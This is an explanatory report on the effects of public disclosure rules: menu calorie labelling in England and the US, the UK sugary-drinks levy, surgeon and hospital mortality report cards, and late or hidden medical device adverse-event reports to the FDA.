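*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 large chains in England in September 2021 and September 2022. The two sets of menus contained about 31,000 items. After adjusting for the type of food, the average energy content of an item fell by 9 kcal (2 per cent), from 445 to 436 kcal, with a plausible range of 1 to 16 kcal for the reduction.

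Items on the menu in both years, matched by name within each chain, averaged 437 kcal before the rule and 439 after, so there was little sign of reformulation. The items that chains removed averaged 458 kcal, and the new ones averaged 434. Matching by name could miss some reformulation, since a burger relaunched with a smaller patty and a new name would count as one item removed and another added.

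Some categories changed by more than the overall average, and in both directions. Burgers fell by 103 kcal and drinks by 36, while sandwiches rose by 88. Average calories per item fell in pubs and bars and rose in Western fast-food outlets. About 22 per cent of all items exceeded 600 kcal, the most that English health officials suggest for one meal, both before and after the rule.

The study has no comparison group, so the 9 kcal fall is a before-and-after figure. Rapidly rising food prices in 2022 may also have led chains to cut some of their larger dishes. Essman and colleagues note that the calorie content of British menus was steady from 2018 to 2020, so a long-running decline is a less likely explanation.

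The measured effect may be too small. The sample includes only chains that already published calorie figures online voluntarily, about 30 per cent of those covered by the rule. A chain that had never worked out its calories probably had more to learn from doing so. Some chains may also have changed their menus after the rule was announced in July 2021 but before the first data were collected that September.

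Grummon and colleagues followed 59 of the largest American chains from 2012 to 2019. The table shows their averages beside the English ones. The American averages are raw, while Essman and colleagues adjusted the English ones for food type and other menu features.

| Average kcal per item | England, before | England, after | US, before | US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 445 | 436 | 399 | 388 |
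| Items that stayed | 437 | 439 | 369 | 373 |
| Items that chains removed | 458 | – | 478 | 375 |
| New items | – | 434 | 457 | 376 |

As in England, the items that stayed on the menu hardly changed. After allowing for existing trends, Grummon and colleagues estimated that new items had about 113 fewer kcal after labelling, a drop of about 25 per cent. This is the most encouraging result in the research on menus, but it is fragile. When they excluded items sold for less than a year, the estimate fell to 62 kcal and was no longer statistically significant. New items made up about a fifth of the menu in any year, so a cut of 113 kcal should have lowered the overall average by roughly 20 kcal. The estimated change in that average was 2 kcal, which could easily be chance. The study also had no comparison group, because every large chain had to label its menus at about the same time.

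The English result may also reflect ordinary menu turnover rather than labelling. The items English chains removed averaged about 25 kcal more than the new ones they brought in, but the gap at American chains was already 21 kcal before labelling. American chains had known since 2010 that labels were coming, though, so the law may already have influenced their earlier choices.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Effects of Menu Labeling Policies on Transnational Restaurant Chains*, a review of earlier research, lists five American studies in which new items had 57 to 285 fewer kcal than regular ones. By contrast, Food Standards Scotland's *Rapid Evidence Review* reports that across 172 chains in Ontario, Canada, the average serving rose by 40 kcal between 2010 and 2017, and new items had more calories. The calorie content of items that stayed on the menu did not change significantly in Ontario,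 England or the United States.

### What customers bought

If chains mostly change the mix of dishes, customers eat fewer calories only if they order differently. The menu studies cannot show whether that happens, because they count every item equally. Adding salads would lower a chain's average calories per item even if nobody bought them.

Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,578 customers leaving pubs, cafés, restaurants and fast-food outlets in four parts of England, before and after calorie labelling became mandatory (*Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed*). The share who noticed calorie labels rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. Customers still underestimated the calories in their meals, but by less than before.

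Customers' purchases did not change significantly. The average customer bought 1,007 kcal before the rule and 1,081 after. Adjusted for the type of outlet, the time of day and who was eating, the rise was 11 kcal, with a plausible range from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50. The result for calories eaten was similar. The share of all customers who said they had used the labels rose from 2 to 6 per cent. If each of the additional label users had ordered 200 kcal less, the average would have fallen by about 8 kcal, too little for the survey to detect.

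The survey, too, had no comparison group, and its first round took place soon after England lifted its pandemic restrictions. In *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling regulations*, Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026) tried to do better by comparing England with Scotland and Wales, where the rule did not apply. They used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people, covering 13 weeks before the rule and 34 weeks after.

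Several large chains had put the labels on their menus throughout Britain, which complicated the comparison. Kalbus and colleagues therefore dropped large chains from the Scottish and Welsh figures. The rule had probably not affected the remaining businesses, but they were smaller, while the English figures included every kind of outlet.

The study found no detectable change in the calories people bought. It estimated an immediate fall of 96 kcal per person per week, from a starting point of 2,349. The plausible range ran from a 20 per cent cut to a 12 per cent rise, which rules out a dramatic effect but not a modest one. Because the study used a single set of calorie values for the whole year, many of them estimated from similar products, it could detect customers choosing differently but not chains changing their recipes.

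A modest effect is consistent with other research. Kalbus and colleagues cite a recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools health studies, which put the reduction from labels at 11 kcal per meal, or 1.8 per cent. Most of its evidence came from laboratory experiments. Joshua Petimar and colleagues found a larger effect at 104 American fast-food restaurants, which may not be typical. Polden and colleagues report that effect as 54 kcal per purchase, while Food Standards Scotland reports it as 82 kcal nearly a year after national enforcement began.

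The labels may also do some harm. In interviews that Kalbus and colleagues cite, people in England with experience of eating disorders said that calorie counts made their illness or recovery worse.

### Missing and inaccurate labels

One reason for the weak results in England may be that many businesses did not fully comply. Food Standards Scotland reports that the share of outlets showing any calorie information at the point of choice rose from 21 to 80 per cent, but only 15 per cent met all the requirements. In the United States, 94 per cent of the largest chains complied within seven months of enforcement. English councils decide for themselves how to enforce the rule. Enforcement officers in London told researchers that they often put urgent food-safety work first and did little to enforce the rule beyond responding to complaints.

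The labels that do appear are often wrong. English guidance lets businesses estimate calories from standard recipes and allows a figure to be up to 20 per cent out, because portions and ingredients vary. For *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* (2025), Finlay, Jones and colleagues bought dishes from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes and had a laboratory burn them to measure their energy. In the main sample of 236 dishes, 35 per cent of the menu figures were more than 20 per cent out. The guidance does not tell enforcement officers to test for this.

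Menus overstated calories by more than 20 per cent for 23 per cent of dishes and understated them by that much for 11 per cent, so the errors did not generally make food look lower in calories than it was. They are still a problem for anyone studying menus. On the average English item, 20 per cent is 89 kcal, about ten times the fall that Essman and colleagues found. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of items, but a general shift in how chains estimate calories would not, and could be mistaken for a change in the food.

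### A tax that changed recipes

The UK's levy on sugary drinks had a much larger effect. The government announced it in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay according to how much sugar a drink contains:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre |
|---|---|
| 8 g or more | 24p |
| 5 g to just under 8 g | 18p |
| Less than 5 g | Nothing |

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites. Before the levy was announced, 52 per cent of the drinks that could be liable had at least 5 g of sugar. By February 2019, only 15 per cent did, 34 percentage points below the earlier trend. Among exempt drinks, such as fruit juice and milk-based drinks, the share also fell below its trend, by 8 points. The difference-in-differences is therefore about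 26 points, still a very large change.

Many drinks ended up with between 4.5 and 5 g of sugar, just under the threshold. Unlike the bunching of hygiene scores in Los Angeles, this reflected a real change, because the makers had taken out sugar. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* compared the same fizzy drinks over time and found significant cuts in sugar, so the makers had reformulated existing drinks, not only changed the range on sale.

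But drinks are easier to change than meals. A maker can replace sugar with a sweetener and keep the bottle the same size, whereas cutting the calories in a pie often means making it smaller. BMJ Group, which published the English menu study, notes that large chains are reluctant to cut portions because of how customers might react. Essman and colleagues found that drinks had one of the largest percentage falls in calories.

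Drinks makers also had more time, with two years' notice of the levy. Fifty days after the announcement, the share of sugary drinks had not changed. The English menu study ended five months after labelling began, so it could have missed slower changes, but the American study continued into 2019 and found no reformulation either.

*Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* describes two policies besides the levy that encouraged sugar reduction, a public awareness campaign and a government challenge to the food industry to cut sugar by 20 per cent. Supermarkets were already reducing the sugar in their own-brand drinks before the government announced the levy. Comparison with the exempt drinks helps to account for general pressure to cut sugar, but not for any pressure that applied only to fizzy drinks.

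Even so, the levy gave companies a reason to act that did not depend on customers. A maker that cut a drink from 8 g of sugar to 4.9 g saved 24p on every litre, whereas a restaurant that cuts a dish from 900 kcal to 850 gains only if customers read the label and care about the difference.

Fizzy drinks offer a comparison outside restaurants. In 2014, those sold in Britain already had their sugar content printed on the label, and 71 per cent of the products in the labelling study contained at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml. By 2018, after the levy, 18 per cent did.

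## Looking for gaming of the measure: hospital and surgeon report cards

Drinks makers avoided the sugar levy by selling drinks with less sugar, as the government intended. A surgeon whose death rate is published can lower it by operating better, or can game it by operating on healthier patients. Heart surgery is a good place to look for gaming because researchers can also track patients who did not have surgery.

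### What New York publishes

In 1989, New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, after its records showed large differences in performance, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The first reports covered coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. The state released death rates for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Private firms also publish hospital death rates, but at the time only these two states had mandatory public reports based on detailed clinical records.

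Some hospitals take sicker patients than others, so the state adjusts for it. As Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe, hospitals send in a record of each patient covering about 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. A statistical model estimates how likely a patient with that record was to die in hospital, and the estimates for all of a hospital's patients add up to its expected deaths. The published figure is the risk-adjusted mortality rate:

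(actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate

If six patients die at a hospital where the model predicted eight deaths, and the state average is 2.5 per cent, the hospital's adjusted rate is (6 ÷ 8) × 2.5, or about 1.9 per cent. The state also flags hospitals that are significantly better or worse than average.

These ratings are more informative than New York's restaurant grades seem to be. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarises research by Ashish Jha that found an adjusted death rate of 1.59 per cent among patients of the hospitals and surgeons ranked best in the latest available report, and 2.78 per cent among patients of the worst-ranked quarter. The gap is striking given how old the reports are, with the state releasing its 1999 results in September 2002.

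### Turning away the sickest patients

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients and 4 die, a death rate of 4 per cent. If she had turned away the 10 sickest, 2 of whom died, her death rate would have been 2 in 90, or 2.2 per cent, with no improvement in her surgery. But if 3 of those 10 had died without the operation, deaths among the original 100 would have risen from 4 to 5.

How well risk adjustment corrects for this depends on how much of the patients' risk the model captures. In the table, the state average death rate is 3 per cent. One version of the model captures the full risk to the 10 sickest patients and predicts 2 deaths among them. The other captures half that risk and predicts 1. Both versions predict 2 deaths among the other 90 patients.

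| | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full danger recognised, all 100 treated | 4 | 4 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Full danger recognised, 10 turned away | 2 | 2 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Half recognised, all 100 treated | 4 | 3 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Half recognised, 10 turned away | 2 | 2 | 2.2% | 3.0% |

A surgeon gains nothing by turning patients away if the records capture how ill they are, but if the records capture only half of the danger, she can still cut her adjusted rate by a quarter this way. Surgeons usually know more than the records contain, because two patients diagnosed with diabetes can be in very different health.

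*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons to expect selection even under a good model. Skill probably matters most for very sick patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthy ones is hard to tell from a strong one. Surgeons may also fear bad luck more than they value good luck. For a surgeon who does 100 operations a year, one unexpected death raises her raw death rate by a percentage point, and a few could put her at the bottom of a public list.

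A surgeon could also game the figure through the adjustment. If the surgeon in the third row of the table recorded more of her patients' existing conditions, raising her expected deaths from 3 to 4, her adjusted rate would fall from 4 to 3 per cent without her turning anyone away. The state limits this by auditing hospitals' data.

In a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that the reports had led them to accept healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for a severely ill patient. Doctors may also have selected healthier patients for angioplasty, a procedure that reopens a blocked artery without open surgery. Between 1998 and 2000, 0.83 per cent of angioplasty patients died in hospital in New York, which required hospitals to publish their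 results, against 1.54 per cent in Michigan, which did not. The difference disappeared once Moscucci and colleagues allowed for how ill the patients were. New York's doctors were treating healthier patients, though this comparison cannot show that the reports were the reason.

In 2006, the New York State Department of Health began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition with dangerously low blood pressure, out of its public reports (*Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015*, 2018). A surgeon can now operate on such a patient without risking her published rate, but the reports don't show how well hospitals treat these patients.

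### Following everyone who had a heart attack

If a study looks only at people who had surgery, a change in the patients can look like a change in the surgeons. Dranove and colleagues avoided this by also following heart attack patients. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack cases arrive, whereas most bypass operations are planned and surgeons can decline them. They used 1987 to 1994 insurance claims from Medicare, the federal programme that covers older Americans, to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states. They measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before.

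| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990–1994 | Heart attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All other states | +9.4% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery became a healthier group. Using all eight years of data and allowing for hospital characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimated this shift at about 4 to 5 per cent. They measured illness by past hospital costs, which is a rough guide because about 70 per cent of heart attack patients had none. They got similar results when they counted days in hospital instead.

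The consequences differed between healthier and sicker patients. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before had more bypass operations and slightly fewer later admissions for heart failure. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, admissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by a little under half a point. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but did not clearly change in the other.

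Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. In that group, the report cards seemed to have cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. Using the same claims records, the policy therefore appears to have saved lives if researchers count only the people who had surgery, but to have harmed the sick if they count everyone who might have needed it.

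The cause of the harm is less clear. In the main estimates, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, and the average bypass patient became healthier largely because hospitals did more bypasses on healthier patients. The clear decline in treatment for sicker patients was in angioplasty, which the bypass reports did not cover. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures on sick patients. When they used only the three neighbouring states as the comparison group, the bypass rate among sicker patients did fall, by about one percentage point.

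Some of the sorting was also useful. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may well treat them better, and patients benefit when a weak hospital sends a difficult case to a strong one. The study covers at most four years of report cards, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run benefits could be large.

Other researchers found less selection. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients*, studied a short period in Pennsylvania when hospitals already had a reason to improve their figures but patients could not yet see them. Deaths among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Healthier patients and better surgery would each have lowered the rate, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that neither had happened. Surgeons may still have become more selective once their names were published. A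 study reviewed in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues) found that publishing surgeons' death rates for planned bowel cancer operations in England did not change the proportion of patients who had surgery.

### What poorly rated hospitals did

New York's reports gained their reputation from a fall in the state's risk-adjusted bypass mortality, which one early evaluation put at 41 per cent. But between 1987 and 1992, unadjusted mortality among Medicare bypass patients also fell nationwide, by 19 per cent compared with 33 per cent in New York. William Ghali and colleagues found that New York's decline from 1990 to 1992 was not significantly different from that in Massachusetts, which had no report cards.

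Cutler and colleagues instead compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. A hospital that the state flagged for high mortality did about 5 fewer bypasses a month over the next year, or about 10 per cent fewer. It lost only lower-risk patients. If flagged hospitals had been refusing the sickest patients to protect their figures, the loss should have been among high-risk patients.

Adjusted mortality at flagged hospitals also fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year after a flag, from an average of 3.8 per cent beforehand, and stayed lower for three years. This is the best evidence in the New York research that a bad rating led to better surgery. It is compatible with the findings of Dranove and colleagues, because a few flagged hospitals could have improved while surgeons across the state became choosier about their patients.

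Some of that improvement is probably luck. A hospital can be flagged because of poor surgery, an unlucky year or both, and bad luck seldom repeats, so the average flagged hospital will look better later even if it changes nothing. This is called regression to the mean. It affects the result from Cutler and colleagues because they compared each hospital with its own earlier record, which included the bad results that led to the flag. The same problem affects an earlier study by Edward Hannan and colleagues, in which adjusted mortality fell from 7.12 to 2.77 per cent over four years in the hospitals that started with the highest rates, but only from 2.72 to 2.19 per cent in those that started with the lowest.

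### Professional pride

Hospitals that the state flagged as especially good did not gain a significant number of patients. Surveys have suggested that cardiologists made little use of the reports when referring patients. If good results brought so little business, hospitals that improved may have had other motives. Cutler and colleagues mention concern for patients and for reputation, and cite Stanley Dziuban and colleagues, who explained one poorly rated New York hospital's improvement this way.

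Jonathan Kolstad (2013) tried to measure this motive among bypass surgeons in Pennsylvania. He separated what the report cards taught surgeons about their own performance from the cards' effect on patient demand. He estimated that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the news about their performance as to the financial incentive. In terms of the action cycle, the surgeons were both the disclosers and the most important users of the information.

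If so, publication may not always be necessary. Ontario first gave hospitals confidential reports on their bypass results and only later made them public. Campanella and colleagues report that adjusted 30-day mortality fell by 29 per cent between the years without reports (1991–1993) and the years with confidential ones (1994–1998). In-hospital deaths also fell faster than in the rest of Canada during the confidential period. There was no further decline from 1999 to 2001, when the reports were public. This does not prove that private feedback works as well as publication, because the easiest improvements may already have been made by 1999 and hospitals may have expected the reports to become public. Confidential reports also give surgeons less reason than public ones to refuse high-risk patients.

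### Medicare's national programme

Hospital Compare, a federal website, extended public reporting to hospitals across the country. From 2005 it published how often hospitals followed recommended steps, such as giving aspirin, when treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It added death rates in 2008.

*Letting it all hang out does not seem to matter* (2012), by Andrew Ryan and colleagues, compared Medicare patients' deaths from the three conditions the website reported with deaths from stroke, hip fracture and gastrointestinal bleeding, which it did not cover, from 2000 to 2008. Deaths from all three reported conditions fell, but once the study allowed for existing trends, reporting had almost no effect on deaths from heart attack and pneumonia and at most a modest effect on deaths from heart failure. Patients did not move to better hospitals.

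Yet the published scores for following recommended steps rose. Ryan suggested that hospitals might just have been writing down care they already gave, and compared the narrow measures to "teaching to the test". But hospitals did not always distort care to suit a measure. When Medicare's partners published how quickly hospitals gave antibiotics to pneumonia patients, critics feared that doctors would diagnose pneumonia too readily. Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that the share of patients with respiratory symptoms who received that diagnosis rose only from 10 to 11 per cent, and antibiotic use from 34 to 35 per cent.

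Joynt, Orav and colleagues (2016), in *Public reporting of mortality rates for hospitalized medicare patients*, used records of more than 20 million patients from 2005 to 2012 to test whether adding death rates to public reporting helped. The figures below are changes in the share of patients who died within 30 days, in percentage points per quarter.

| | Before death rates went public | After | Slowdown |
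|---|---|---|---|
| Reported conditions | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| Other conditions | −0.17 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Deaths kept falling, but more slowly, and the slowdown was greater for the reported conditions by about 0.07 points a quarter. Joynt and colleagues therefore found no sign that publishing death rates sped up improvement. The result is weak evidence that publication slowed it, because deaths from the reported conditions had been falling by almost a point a year, which was hard to sustain, and the two groups' trends already differed before 2008. Hospitals had also been publishing other measures since 2005, so the study tests the effect of adding death rates to an existing programme.

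### Reviews of the whole literature

Campanella and colleagues pooled 10 studies and found that the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with public reporting, with a plausible range of 8 to 21 per cent, though results varied widely between studies. They classed 14 of the 27 studies in their full review as before-and-after comparisons of the same hospitals. Pooling such studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove their bias.

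Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between 2000 and 2020 and judged them too different to pool. Of the 16 that measured mortality, 6 found a reduction, 7 found no effect and 3 had mixed results. The reviewers call this moderate evidence of benefit, which overstates the mortality results. Both studies of hospital-acquired infections found lower rates after reporting became compulsory. There was also some evidence of gaming outside surgery. England cut waiting times for planned treatment relative to Wales by publishing hospitals' performance against targets and penalising failure, but hospitals may have moved patients around to meet the targets.

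The 2026 review by Leivaditis and colleagues similarly reports modest gains in some outcomes of heart and chest surgery, and a risk that surgeons avoid dangerous cases. It is a narrative review that did not formally assess the quality of each study, so it is better evidence of the profession's concerns than of the size of any effect.

Voluntary reporting also allows selection, because hospitals choose whether to take part. In an American stroke programme that let hospitals decide whether to publish their results, 65.3 per cent had agreed by June 2021, according to *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*. Patients at those hospitals were more likely to receive all the recommended care, but hospitals that performed well were also more likely to have volunteered.

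## Checking whether the reports arrive: medical device failures reported to the FDA

New York could audit a hospital's death rate because the hospital kept a record of every bypass patient, but nobody keeps a record of every medical device that fails. When an insulin pump or a heart valve fails in the United States, the public usually learns of it only if the maker tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before asking whether requiring these reports makes devices safer, a researcher has to find out how many of the required reports the FDA receives.

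### The duty and the database

US federal regulations give a medical device manufacturer 30 calendar days to report after it receives information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and it must investigate each event. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

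Under the rules on FindLaw, hospitals must also report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. As a result, more than 95 per cent of reports come from manufacturers (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

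The FDA puts the reports in a database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which has been open to the public since 1999 and receives more than two million reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. The agency uses the reports to decide whether to warn doctors or seek a recall.

Suppose a surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals it in one action, misfires during an operation and the patient bleeds heavily. The report can go missing at any of these points:

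1. The surgeon stops the bleeding and nobody records a problem.
2. Staff record the bleeding but blame the surgeon's technique, not the stapler.
3. The hospital complains to the maker, which decides that the event does not meet the legal test.
4. The maker accepts that it must report, but does so a year late.
5. The maker reports on time, in a file that the public cannot see.

Late reports are the easiest of these to study, because they did eventually arrive.

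### How late, and whose

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the maker's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
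|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or impossible | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,500 reports, or 13.5 per cent, were late, two-thirds of them by more than six months. The press release from BMJ Group, which published the study, put the figure at over 1.2 million, but that includes reports with no usable date. For some of these, the recorded dates would mean that the FDA received the report before the maker knew about the event. The true share of late reports was 29 per cent if all the reports without usable dates were late, and 16 per cent if they were late as often as the rest.

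The late reports included 1,004 deaths, about 7 per cent of the deaths in the study. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those about low-risk devices.

Three of the 3,028 makers accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports: Becton Dickinson with 25.2 per cent, Medtronic with 19.5 and Dentsply with 10.1. Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. About 42,000 of them, or 7 per cent, concerned one glucose monitor. Its maker sent on-time reports steadily throughout the period but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

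The study could not establish the makers' motives, though in some cases they may have been hiding bad news. In an interview for AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events* (2025), Alexander Everhart said the batches suggested that makers were sitting on information, "maybe not in a nefarious way". There are also two more innocent explanations for at least some of the delay.

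The pandemic covers most of the study period. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* found 2,080 dental implant reports that seem to have come from one manufacturer in a single bulk submission. These reports used stock wording that cited FDA guidance on reporting during a pandemic. Some manufacturers wrote that they had stored reports of non-fatal injuries to send later.

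Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports did not come from customer complaints it had left unreported. It said they came from a review of 2 million service records, some from 2018, that it carried out after an inspection in March 2020. If the company's account is accurate, it had never recognised these events as reportable. Without the inspection, they might never have reached the FDA, and Becton Dickinson would have looked more punctual in the study. A maker that files nothing has no late reports, so a ranking by lateness can favour the companies with the worst reporting records.

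### Events that never reach the FDA

Counting missing reports requires a source that makers do not control. The available sources each cover only part of the problem.

Harm to patients often goes unrecorded in the hospital, before a device maker could hear of it. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a 2012 federal report on a sample of Medicare patients, which estimated that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the harm those patients suffered from their care in October 2008. The figure covers every kind of harm, including infections and drug errors, so the share for devices could be higher or lower.

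Health professionals are well placed to notice device failures, but surveys also suggest that most of those who notice one do not report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45 per cent had come across harm or a fault involving a device, but only 17 per cent had ever reported one. The results varied a great deal between surveys, and the two percentages come from slightly different sets of studies.

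Linking the harm to the device is a separate problem. April Strange, a 33-year-old Illinois woman, bled to death in 2013 during an operation to remove a benign growth from her liver. Her surgeon testified that a stapler had malfunctioned, but someone had thrown it away after the operation, and its maker argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect. The case ended in a settlement.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal many alleged injuries at once. In 2013 Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out how few injuries the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had reported, and called the reporting system "haphazard". Within months the company had filed a single report with a spreadsheet of about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating from 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The allegations don't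 prove that the robot caused the injuries, and the company may have reported some of the cases before. But doctors who checked the database in 2012 would not have known that so many patients were complaining.

Registries are better, because they record both patients whose devices worked and patients whose devices failed. The FDA required a registry for the Sapien 3, a replacement heart valve, and the maker used it to report more than 1,800 deaths between 2016 and early 2019. But many people who need such a valve are already very ill, so a death in the registry does not necessarily mean the valve failed. None of these sources gives the share of device failures that are never reported to the FDA.

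### Reports that only the FDA could read

For about twenty years, device makers could meet their reporting duty without the public seeing what they reported. From 1997 the FDA let some of them send quarterly spreadsheets of "well-known" problems in place of individual reports. It granted 108 exemptions under this programme, called alternative summary reporting, according to a 2019 statement by the director of its device centre (Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*).

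Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that before the programme began, about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. He said summaries made it easier to spot a new fault or a sudden rise in an old one. But the FDA left the summary spreadsheets out of MAUDE, its public database, and later said their format was incompatible. In 2017 manufacturers reported about 481,000 events in these spreadsheets, about half the number of records added to MAUDE. Robert Califf, who ran the agency in 2016, said he had never heard of the programme.

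After a surgical stapler jammed during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000.

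That comparison overstates the gap, because makers also filed public reports under "staples". The FDA's full count for 2011 to 2018 was nearly 110,000 malfunctions and injuries, of which 56,000 had been hidden, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. So about half of the reports were public, though a surgeon who searched only for staplers would have found far fewer.

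The arrangement also distorted competition. Medtronic used the exemption for its staplers until July 2017, while Ethicon, its main rival, said it had never done so. MAUDE therefore contained a fuller account of Ethicon's problems than of Medtronic's. Christine Posin, a consultant and former manager at a device company, said sales representatives could print out the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products.

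The FDA withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019, and KFF Health News published its investigation the next month. The agency convened a panel of advisers, who backed moving staplers out of the lowest risk class, which includes bandages and tongue depressors. In 2021 the FDA moved them to a class with more oversight. It had held the hidden reports for years without taking this step, and acted once outsiders could see them. This is one case, and the agency may have had other reasons, but it suggests that reporting to the public can have effects that reporting the same facts to a regulator does not.

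In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme, revoked the last 13 makers' exemptions and released more than six million records. The disclosures raised the number of known breast implant injuries to more than 350,000, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

Under a newer programme, makers of thousands of types of device can still summarise malfunctions, though not deaths or serious injuries, in reports that the public can read. Other exemptions remained more obscure. KFF Health News had found that makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, could file one "injury" report with as many as 1,175 cases from lawsuits attached, and only the FDA could see those cases. Shuren's statement did not mention these other exemptions.

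*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 BMJ study, which reported that summary reporting had continued under exemptions that the FDA never announced. In 11 per cent of the summaries, the maker had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events, a small number beside two million reports a year. The lack of detail is more serious because it leaves doctors with almost no information about what went wrong. Of the reports, 57 per cent described harm with no identified problem in the device or its use, and 38 per cent gave "insufficient information" as the device problem.

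### Why a rising count may be good news

The FDA's files contain about 304,000 device records for 2010, 1.05 million for 2018 and 2.89 million for 2025. The count rose more than ninefold in fifteen years, but this does not mean that American medical devices became that much more dangerous.

The published count can mislead. For example, a company's pumps might fail 1,000 times in a year, and the company might report 100 of those failures. The next year it improves the pump, which fails 800 times, and sets up a better complaint system that catches half of the failures. It then files 400 reports, four times as many as the year before, even though failures have fallen by a fifth.

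Medtronic's public reports of staple malfunctions and injuries also rose when it lost its exemption, from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, with no sign that the staples had become eleven times worse. Publicity can increase reporting too. Reports about Philips machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, were very rare before the company recalled the machines in June 2021 and were still climbing a year later, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'medical device reports'*. The low early count was a warning sign, because journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

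Routine events also dominate the totals. Between May and September 2026, the second most common problem in openFDA, the agency's public data service, was implants failing to fuse with the bone, with nearly 159,000 cases. Most of these involve dental implants, so the national total could shift if a few dental companies changed how they file.

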